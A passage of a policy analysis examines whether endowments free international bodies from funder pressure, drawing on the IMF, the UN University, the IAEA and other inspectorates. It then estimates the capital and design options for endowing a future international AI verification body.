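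The Board kept tight control of the budget after income recovered. It approves the budget every year, and it held spending roughly constant after inflation for about a decade before agreeing to a modest increase in 2021. This shows that member states can keep firm control of a body's spending even when it doesn't need their money. It is not a test of endowment income in particular, because the endowment paid out nothing for much of that time.

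Financial independence has not kept politics out of the IMF's lending either. *Global Horse Trading* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2009) compared IMF lending to almost 200 countries between 1951 and 2004. It found that countries were more likely to have an IMF programme while they held a temporary seat on the UN Security Council, even after controlling for economic conditions. It also found some evidence that these countries got easier terms. The IMF's major shareholders probably favoured these countries because they wanted their votes on the Council. The shareholders used their influence on the IMF's board and did not need to threaten its budget.

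### The American withdrawals of January 2026

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international bodies, 31 of them in the UN system (IISD, 2026). For the UN bodies, withdrawal means that the United States stops taking part in them or funding them (IBFD, *United States Orders Withdrawal from 66 International Entities*, 2026). The list included the United Nations University, which appears to be the only body on it with a large endowment. The Crop Trust and the IMF were not listed.

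The university had almost no US government funding to lose. The US government is not among its listed donors for 2025, though American foundations are. Its budget for the next two years did not depend on a US contribution, so the order caused no shortfall.

A body without an endowment would have come through the order just as well if it, too, had received no American money. The endowment probably helped only indirectly, by making it easier for the university to do without that money in the first place.

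The UN's population agency, which was also on the list, relies on voluntary contributions. PBS reports that Trump cut its American funding in his first term and that President Biden restored it in 2021. The reason for the cut was a Republican claim that the agency took part in coercive abortions in China. A State Department review in 2022 found no evidence for the claim.

The secretariat of the UN climate convention relies partly on dues, and the American share is more than a fifth of its core budget. When Trump announced in January 2025 that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, Michael Bloomberg's charity offered to cover that share. A body funded by dues can therefore also find a donor to replace lost contributions, but it can hardly plan on one, and a private donor can stop giving as easily as a state.

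These two bodies can most fairly be compared with the Crop Trust, because all three had taken large sums from the United States. The Trust kept the income from money it had already received, while the other two had to find replacement funding. However much the university's endowment earns, the international staff at its New York centre still need American visas.

### What researchers have found

Most research on this question compares dues with voluntary contributions, because too few international bodies have endowments for a statistical study.

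Klaus Goetz and Ronny Patz's *Resourcing International Organizations* (2017) introduces a collection of studies on how international bodies raise and spend money. It describes organisations that draw on increasingly varied sources and have become more complicated internally as a result, with their administrators playing a larger part in managing money. The Crop Trust, a small example, signed 577 agreements over ten years, 90 of them with donors. More sources make a body less dependent on any one, but each adds its own conditions and reporting requirements.

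Erin Graham's *Transforming International Institutions* (2023) traces how the UN's funding rules changed. The original principle was that members would pay dues and decide together how to spend them. In the 1960s, states adopted rules that let donors attach their own conditions to voluntary gifts. These rules attracted little attention at the time, but decades later donors were using them on a large scale. Although the governing councils still met and voted, many of the real decisions were by then made in contracts between the secretariat and individual donors.

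Her argument partly supports endowments, because untied capital returns the decision to a board. But it also explains why a partial endowment provides less independence than one might expect. The board controls the endowment's payout, while donors influence whatever they fund through contracts. At both the university and the Crop Trust, more than half of spending is funded from outside the endowment.

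Any comparison of existing bodies will also suffer from selection bias, because states choose which organisations to endow and have mostly chosen ones that threaten nobody.

### Levers that money does not remove

UNMOVIC, which the UN Security Council created in 1999 to look for banned weapons in Iraq, came closest to being an inspectorate with its own money. Its budget came from 0.8% of the revenue from Iraqi oil sales, which the UN controlled at the time, so no state could cut off its funding by refusing to pay dues.

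UNMOVIC, the UN weapons inspection body for Iraq, had a secure income that paid for trained staff and laboratories, but this could not get its inspectors into Iraq or prevent the war. Iraq refused to admit them until November 2002. They left in March 2003, on the advice of the United States, just before the American-led invasion. The Security Council closed the body in 2007 and gave its unspent money to Iraq.

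States can put pressure on an endowed body in at least five ways.

The first limit on independence is control over appointments. In April 2002, members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects chemical plants, voted to dismiss its director-general, José Bustani. The United States had pressed for his dismissal and threatened to withhold its dues. A tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him damages, but he did not return. An endowment would have weakened the threat over dues, though the members could still have voted him out. At the United Nations University, the UN Secretary-General and the head of UNESCO appoint the Council. Its members serve as individuals, which keeps donors at a distance, but anyone who influences those two officials can influence the university.

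States can also change an endowed body's mandate. UN80, a UN-wide reform, is meant to identify duplication between agencies, and the United Nations University has warned that any structural changes could affect its organisation and governance. The university's endowment would not prevent a merger and might even make it a more attractive partner.

Host governments control visas and premises, and often more. Each of the university's institutes has a subject set by its statute and its agreement with the host country. An institute that wanted to move into a subject its host disliked might have to renegotiate the agreement first.

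States can also influence an endowed body by controlling the information it needs, and for an inspectorate this is probably the most important form of influence. In 2013 the IMF censured Argentina for failing to correct its inaccurate inflation figures. The IMF had ample income, but it still relied on Argentina for the official numbers.

Finally, a body that wants to grow has to ask for more money. The university has agreed to open two new institutes, one on AI in Bologna and one on forecasting and planning for the future in Kőszeg, Hungary. A government that offers to host an institute can influence what it studies before any researchers arrive.

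An endowment changes how states can put pressure on a body. A finance ministry can quietly delay a payment and blame its parliament. Dismissing a director or rewriting a mandate usually takes a vote, so a state must find allies and give a public reason. This gives the body some protection because pressure is slower and more visible, but a powerful state can often win the vote.

### The worry that a secure body will drift

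Many people have the opposite concern, that a body with a guaranteed income will stop doing its job. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith complained that most of Oxford's professors had given up even pretending to teach, because their pay did not depend on it. In *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999), Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore argued more broadly that international bureaucracies can become so attached to their own rules and routines that they work against the purposes they were set up to serve.

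Governments may pay less attention to a body once they have endowed it, because they no longer have to review it each year before approving a payment. A government that gave capital in 2008 may have no staff left who remember why. There is some evidence of this at the Crop Trust. When the reviewers surveyed its Donors' Council in 2025, only 14 of the 62 people they invited replied, despite several reminders.

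But yearly funding causes drift too. The Crop Trust strayed from its plan by taking on more projects, which donors pay for as they go, while its endowment paid for more and more of the routine care of seeds. Graham's history suggests that the same thing happens on a larger scale across the UN, as agencies build programmes around what individual donors will fund.

States can supervise a body without paying its running costs, as they do with the IMF. A board that controls the budget and can dismiss managers has better remedies for bad work than withholding contributions, which punishes the whole organisation for the failures of a few people.

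Smith's complaint about idleness still applies to an inspectorate, where idleness is hard to detect. Inspectors who make only routine visits and find nothing write reports that look the same as those of inspectors who searched hard and found everyone complying. Letting states withhold funds would be a poor remedy, because a state with something to hide would gladly keep paying inspectors who never found it.

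## An endowment for an AI verification body

No international body checks whether states and companies keep to an agreement on AI. Researchers have described in some detail what such a body might inspect, but its budget is much less certain. The size of the endowment would depend on that budget.

### What the inspectors would do

The size of a verification body would depend largely on what states agree to. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says its report *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) explores five families of possible agreements and how states could verify each one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also covers narrower goals that may be easier to check. A body that only counted AI chips would need far fewer people than one that had to find out what the chips were doing.

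At the demanding end, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, have drafted a full treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. Their draft bans the largest training runs, the computing jobs that produce new AI models, and sets up a technical body to coordinate the checks. These include:

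- continuous monitoring, inside declared data centres, of every cluster larger than 16 H100 chips or the equivalent (the H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025)
- tracking new chips from the factory to the data centre
- approval of medium-sized training runs by American and Chinese inspectors who are physically present
- interviews with researchers who might be doing banned work
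- "challenge inspections" of suspected sites at 24 hours' notice, up to 20 times a year in any one country.

The members of the treaty's Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would pay for all this through assessed contributions. They would also adopt the budget, which would require consensus. The funding article sets no amount and has no fallback for years when the two disagree. Of the arrangements described so far, this one gives the states under inspection the most control over the money.

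Cost estimates are hard to find even for smaller verification tasks. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) looks for methods governments could introduce within about a year to catch breaches of export controls, but it assesses their costs only qualitatively. The best guide to a budget is therefore what existing inspectorates spend.

### What existing inspectorates spend

Three bodies do comparable work. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants. The Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of stations that listen for nuclear explosions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks, through what it calls safeguards, that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The table shows the capital that would replace their dues, at $1.17 to the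 euro:

| Inspectorate | Budget for 2026 | Capital at 3% | Capital at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW | $97 million | $3.2 billion | $2.4 billion |
| CTBTO | $139 million | $4.6 billion | $3.5 billion |
| IAEA safeguards | $197 million | $6.6 billion | $4.9 billion |
| All three | $434 million | $14.5 billion | $10.8 billion |

The first figure is the OPCW's whole budget of €82.9 million, as approved by member states (OPCW, 2025). Only €33.2 million of it is for verification, but an AI body would also need managers, lawyers and a building. The second figure comes from the CTBTO's *The Organization*, which also reports that the CTBTO has over 300 staff.

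The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) lists €172.4 million for safeguards in 2026, but this total adds €146.0 million and $26.5 million as if a euro and a dollar were worth the same. It also leaves out general management, which has its own budget line. If safeguards bore a proportionate share of that line, they would cost about $250 million a year and need $6.3 billion of capital at 4%.

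These sums are large for foreign ministries but small for the AI industry. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's count after their first-quarter results, and Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their plans. At that rate, the four companies spend nearly $2 billion a day, so less than six days of their spending would endow all three inspectorates at 4%.

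### A rough budget for watching data centres

An AI inspectorate could cost more than any of the three, because the MIRI draft calls for continuous monitoring, whereas the IAEA mostly makes visits. The nuclear policy specialists John Carlson and John Tilemann write in The Korea Times' *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* that the agency has some 800 inspectors, who carry out almost 3,000 field checks a year. The 800 probably includes analysts and technicians. Safeguards therefore cost about $250,000 per person and $66,000 per check.

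The IAEA monitors over 700 nuclear facilities with roughly one person for each. It uses some 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals to keep a record between visits. Scher and colleagues point out that American nuclear regulators are more cautious and keep two resident inspectors at every commercial power plant. Keeping one inspector on site at all hours takes about five people, allowing for shifts and holidays.

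Suppose an AI body had to watch 500 data centres, and each member of staff cost what the IAEA's do:

| Method | Staff | Yearly cost | Capital at 3% | Capital at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras and regular visits | 500 | $125 million | $4.2 billion | $3.1 billion |
| Two resident inspectors per site | 1,000 | $250 million | $8.3 billion | $6.3 billion |
| One inspector present at all hours | 2,500 | $625 million | $20.8 billion | $15.6 billion |

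The 500 is only a guess. If the United States and China each insisted on having their own inspector present at all hours, the last row would double. AI engineers might also cost much more than $250,000 each, because the companies they inspect would be competing to hire them.

Challenge inspections attract most of the political attention, but they are cheap compared with a permanent presence. Twenty a year in the United States and twenty in China would cost under $3 million at the IAEA's average cost per inspection, and $26 million if each were ten times as expensive. The examples below use a budget of $200 million a year, about what IAEA safeguards cost, which would need an endowment of $5 billion paying out 4% a year.

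### If costs outgrow the payout

If the payout stays constant in real terms while the body's costs grow by a fraction g each year above inflation, the share of those costs that it covers after t years is:

Coverage = 1 / (1 + g)^t

| Yearly growth in costs | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Coverage falls to half in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 91% | 82% | 67% | 35 years |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% | 7 years |
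| 25% | 33% | 11% | 1% | 3 years |

The board could keep paying the full cost by spending the capital. The $5 billion would then last about 16 years if costs grew by 10% a year, and 10 years if they grew by 25%.

Whether costs would grow this fast depends a good deal on the treaty. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by about two-thirds each year as methods improve. Inspectors would therefore have to watch ever smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues think clusters of 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. At that rate, the size of cluster that inspectors need to find would drop from 10,000 chips to 100 in just over four years.

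This is one reason the MIRI draft restricts research on more efficient training. If the restriction worked, most of this cost growth would stop. A milder agreement that did not restrict research might be easier to sign, but it would probably cost more to verify after a few years.

Checking how companies use existing models could also become much more expensive. Running a model is fairly harmless while models are weak, so inspectors can concentrate on training. Once a model can do dangerous work itself, inspectors have to know what people are asking it to do. Scher and colleagues warn that these checks may become impossible if governments wait too long.

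Other costs should grow slowly. One company makes about 90% of the most advanced processors for AI chips, so inspectors have only a few factories to watch. A data centre with ten times as many chips does not need ten times as many inspectors, and the limit of 20 challenge inspections per country also holds down inspection costs. Some costs may even fall if chips can report securely on their own use, because inspectors would no longer need to be on site. The MIRI researchers think two to five more years is a reasonable estimate for developing such chips.

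Growth of 10% a year for a decade is plausible, at least for the technical work. Growth of 25% a year is plausible for a few years while the body hires its staff. It is hardly plausible for twenty years, because $200 million a year would grow to $17 billion a year.

### Would dues keep up any better?

Members can in principle raise dues when the work grows. But all three inspectorates have "zero nominal growth" budgets for 2026 and 2027, which means that members pay the same number of euros or dollars while prices rise.

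Demand for IAEA safeguards is growing, but members refused a 3.8% price adjustment for each of the two years. The G-77 and China (2026), a large group of developing countries, objected that the freeze in 2027 amounts to a further cut. The two refusals leave the agency with about 7% less purchasing power in 2027 than it had asked for. If members kept refusing adjustments, inflation at that rate would halve the agency's real budget in 19 years. The EU has told the agency's board that the agency's legal duties will probably require more money.

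The other two bodies are also stretched:

- The OPCW plans 210 inspections of chemical companies in 2026. India (2025) complained that 241 had been the normal number before the pandemic. The OPCW plans to return to 241 in 2027.
- CTBTO (2026) attributes its own frozen budget to "the fiscal challenges of our times", and the EU is concerned about what the freeze will do to the upkeep of the monitoring stations.

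So an endowment with a steady real payout would have served these inspectorates better than their dues do now. Such an endowment would still fall behind an AI body's costs if they grew by 10% a year.

A charge on the industry would keep up more easily. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund on a sliding scale, with no say over who evaluates them, and that a public body approve the fund's budget. The proposal is for private evaluators, but a treaty body could be funded the same way. A charge of three cents on every $100 of the four companies' capital spending would raise about $218 million a year, and the income would grow along with the data centres. But governments would have to collect the charge, as they do with the African Union's import levy, and they could withhold the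 money.

Founders could also raise the capital early and let it grow before inspections begin. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats inspections as a late phase of cooperation, and notes that the IAEA's model agreement on inspections came thirteen years after the agency's founding. At 4% a year, $3 billion would grow to $5 billion over thirteen years. But AI changes quickly, and the body might need the money much sooner. The MIRI draft would require states to declare their chip clusters within 120 days.

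### Owning the companies under inspection

An endowment that aims for 4% has to hold mostly shares, most simply through a fund that tracks the world market. In late 2025, the companies that develop large AI models, run the data centres or make the chips accounted for roughly a fifth of such a fund. If the body put 80% of its $5 billion in one, it would have about $800 million invested in the industry it inspected.

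This gives the body a fairly weak financial reason to go easy on companies. If its inspectors catch a violation by a company that makes up 5% of the world index, and the company's shares fall by 20%, the fund loses $40 million. At a 4% payout rate, that eventually lowers the payout by $1.6 million a year, less than 1% of the budget. An inspector is very unlikely to bury a finding for that amount. But a finding that brought down the whole industry's shares by 30% would cost the fund $240 million, more than a year's payout, and the board would certainly notice.

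Suspicion is probably the bigger problem. A government that disliked a lenient report on a rival's company could point to the body's shares in that company. The inspectors would also know their findings before investors did, so any sale of shares just before a report would look like insider dealing. The IMF handles a similar problem by using outside managers who follow an index. That would address suspicion about the trading, but the body would still own the shares.

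The body could exclude AI companies from its portfolio. Here is roughly what that would cost:

- A custom index fund might charge an extra 0.05% a year. On $4 billion of shares, that is $2 million, which would take about $50 million more capital to cover.
- If AI companies went on to beat other shares by 5 percentage points a year, the fund's real return would be 3.2% instead of 4%. The same budget would need $6.25 billion.
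- If AI companies lagged by 5 points a year, the fund would earn 4.8%, and $4.2 billion would be enough.

Nobody knows which of the last two will happen, so the expected cost is close to the $50 million, which is a low price for removing an obvious conflict of interest.

The one respectable argument for keeping the shares is that they would partly insure the body against a growing workload, since its costs and the value of AI companies both rise when the AI industry grows. But the shares would cover only a small part of the extra cost. If AI shares doubled in value while other shares stayed flat, the payout would rise from $200 million to $232 million. If the work had doubled too, the body would need $400 million. A charge on the industry covers rising costs much better, and doesn't leave the body owning shares in the companies it inspects.

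Exclusion has limits, however. A fund without Microsoft might still hold shares in the banks that lend to data centres and the utilities that power them. Any strict agreement could also hurt the whole stock market, and the MIRI researchers accept that theirs would impose costs on industry and financial markets. If world shares fell by 30% when states signed, a body that had already invested would lose $1.2 billion before its first inspection. Founders should therefore keep the gifts in short-term government bonds until the treaty is in force and markets have adjusted. If this took two years, and the money earned 1% after inflation instead of 4%, the delay would cost around $300 million.

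### The case for escape

The IAEA now faces the funding problem that an endowment is supposed to solve. The United States and China account for 45% of its yearly budget, and both have increasingly paid late. Carlson and Tilemann, writing in The Korea Times, call the delays "bullying behaviour". The EU's June statement, *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), reports the director general's warning that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half the members had not yet paid, including some of the largest contributors.

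Reserves are a weak defence against late or unpaid contributions. The OPCW aims to keep €8–9 million in its working capital fund, enough to cover about five weeks of spending. In late 2025, 32 member states were in arrears. Late payment does damage because some of the money arrives after the year in which the OPCW could have spent it.

With $5 billion already invested, an AI body would have no such bills to send. A guaranteed minimum of 70% of the normal payout would provide $140 million a year and keep about 560 people at work through a long dispute. (This assumes that nobody freezes the assets, and that the host country doesn't expel the staff.)

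An endowment also lets governments commit money while political will is high. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes substantial political will for cooperation, without which there would be no treaty to verify. Political will fades, but later governments cannot withhold money that was given when the treaty was signed.

Under the MIRI draft, either the United States or China can veto the body's budget. If the payout were automatic and only the two countries together could change it, either could veto a cut instead. Each would have a good reason to do so, because the body's inspectors are in its rival's data centres.

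### The case for postponement

That last point also weakens the case for an endowment. A state that withholds its dues stops inspections of its rival as well as of itself, which might be enough to keep both paying. The budget is then most at risk when both want less inspection, and an endowment that the two can change by agreement would not protect against that. The United States and China would also still have some information about each other without the body, because under the draft each runs its own verification effort with its own intelligence services. Smaller countries would lose much more, because many of them could not check on either country on their own.

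The two governments would also see that an endowment stops them from withholding money later, so their finance ministries would bargain harder at the start. They might offer less, ask to pay in instalments, or want a refund clause and more control over the board. Such terms could give a state back most of its leverage before the body hired its first inspector.

The endowment would also need top-ups if costs outgrew its payout. If costs grow by 10% a year, a $200 million budget reaches $390 million after seven years, while the payout is still $200 million. Closing the gap would take another $4.7 billion, nearly as much as the founding gift. If the funders refuse, the body can do only about half its work. Under yearly dues, a state that owed half the budget could have caused the same shortfall in the first year by not paying.

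So with fast-growing costs, the endowment delays funders' leverage by about seven years. The delay still helps, because an endowment that needs topping up every seven years gives a funder two chances to withhold money in twenty years, compared with twenty under annual dues. The body can also open each negotiation early, while it has enough income to survive a refusal. If costs grow by only 2% a year, coverage takes 35 years to fall to half, which most people would consider an escape from that leverage.

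A $5 billion endowment would not give an AI verification body the right to enter sites, and without that right it could do little more than research. In the MIRI draft, a challenge inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States and China can each veto an inspection of their own sites. The inspected country also has to approve the inspectors. Iraq kept the UN's weapons inspectors out for years even though their funding was secure.

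An endowment seems to free a body from dependence on funders for the work it already does, but only to delay that dependence for any work it has to add. The growth rate of costs therefore matters more than the size of the first gift. The case for endowing the body is strongest if the treaty also grants automatic access, because funders would then have few other ways to stop an inspection.

### Three designs

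Founders could endow the whole budget, endow only the core inspections, or set up a spend-down fund. The core should consist of whatever a state with something to hide would most like to stop, such as monitoring at the largest data centres, the register of chips and the challenge inspections. Suppose this is half of the $200 million budget and that its costs grow by 2% a year, since the number of large sites changes slowly. The spend-down fund in the table is large enough for 15 years of costs growing at 10%:

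| | Full endowment | Core endowment | Spend-down fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | $5.0 billion | $2.5 billion | $4.4 billion |
| First year's payout | $200 million | $100 million | $200 million |
| If total costs stay flat | Whole budget, permanently | Half the budget, permanently | Whole budget for 54 years |
| If total costs grow by 10% a year | 39% of the budget after 10 years | 82% of the core after 10 years | Whole budget for 15 years |
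| If total costs grow by 25% a year | 11% of the budget after 10 years | 82% of the core after 10 years | Whole budget for 9 years |
| When funders regain leverage | At each top-up | Every year, over the other half | When the money runs out |

The full endowment does badly if costs grow quickly, because it preserves its capital while the inspectors fall further behind. That is a strange priority for a body whose early years may matter most.

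The spend-down fund is a surprisingly strong option because it covers every bill for 15 years at 10% growth and needs $600 million less than the full endowment. But governments would know when the money was due to run out, and one planning to cheat could wait until then. The body would also be at its weakest when it asked for more money, with a large staff and an empty account. The MIRI researchers expect that a halt might have to last for decades, and they make its end depend on progress in safety, so the founders could not know how many years to fund.

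The core endowment is the cheapest option and the easiest to fund without the United States and China. Twenty other countries could pay for it by contributing $125 million each. Carlson and Tilemann name Japan, South Korea and Australia as states that pay the IAEA in full and on time, and such countries have the most to gain from inspectors who do not depend on Washington or Beijing. However, the United States and China might then cut their own payments, arguing that others had already covered the essentials.

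Funders could still withhold the other half of the budget, which would include research on new ways to monitor chips. Without that research, the core inspections would slowly become easier to evade. The body could probably survive two or three years without research money, but after ten years its inspectors would be monitoring large data centres while the banned work went on in small ones.

If founders managed to raise $5 billion, they would do best to combine two of the designs. Half the money could endow the core permanently, and the other half could go into a spend-down fund for the technical work. That fund would last about 16 years if the costs of the work grew by 10% a year, and about 10 years if they grew by 25%. A charge on AI companies could start paying into the fund in the first year, giving the body a second source of income well before the money ran out. If governments stopped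 collecting the charge, the inspectors would still have years to find a replacement.
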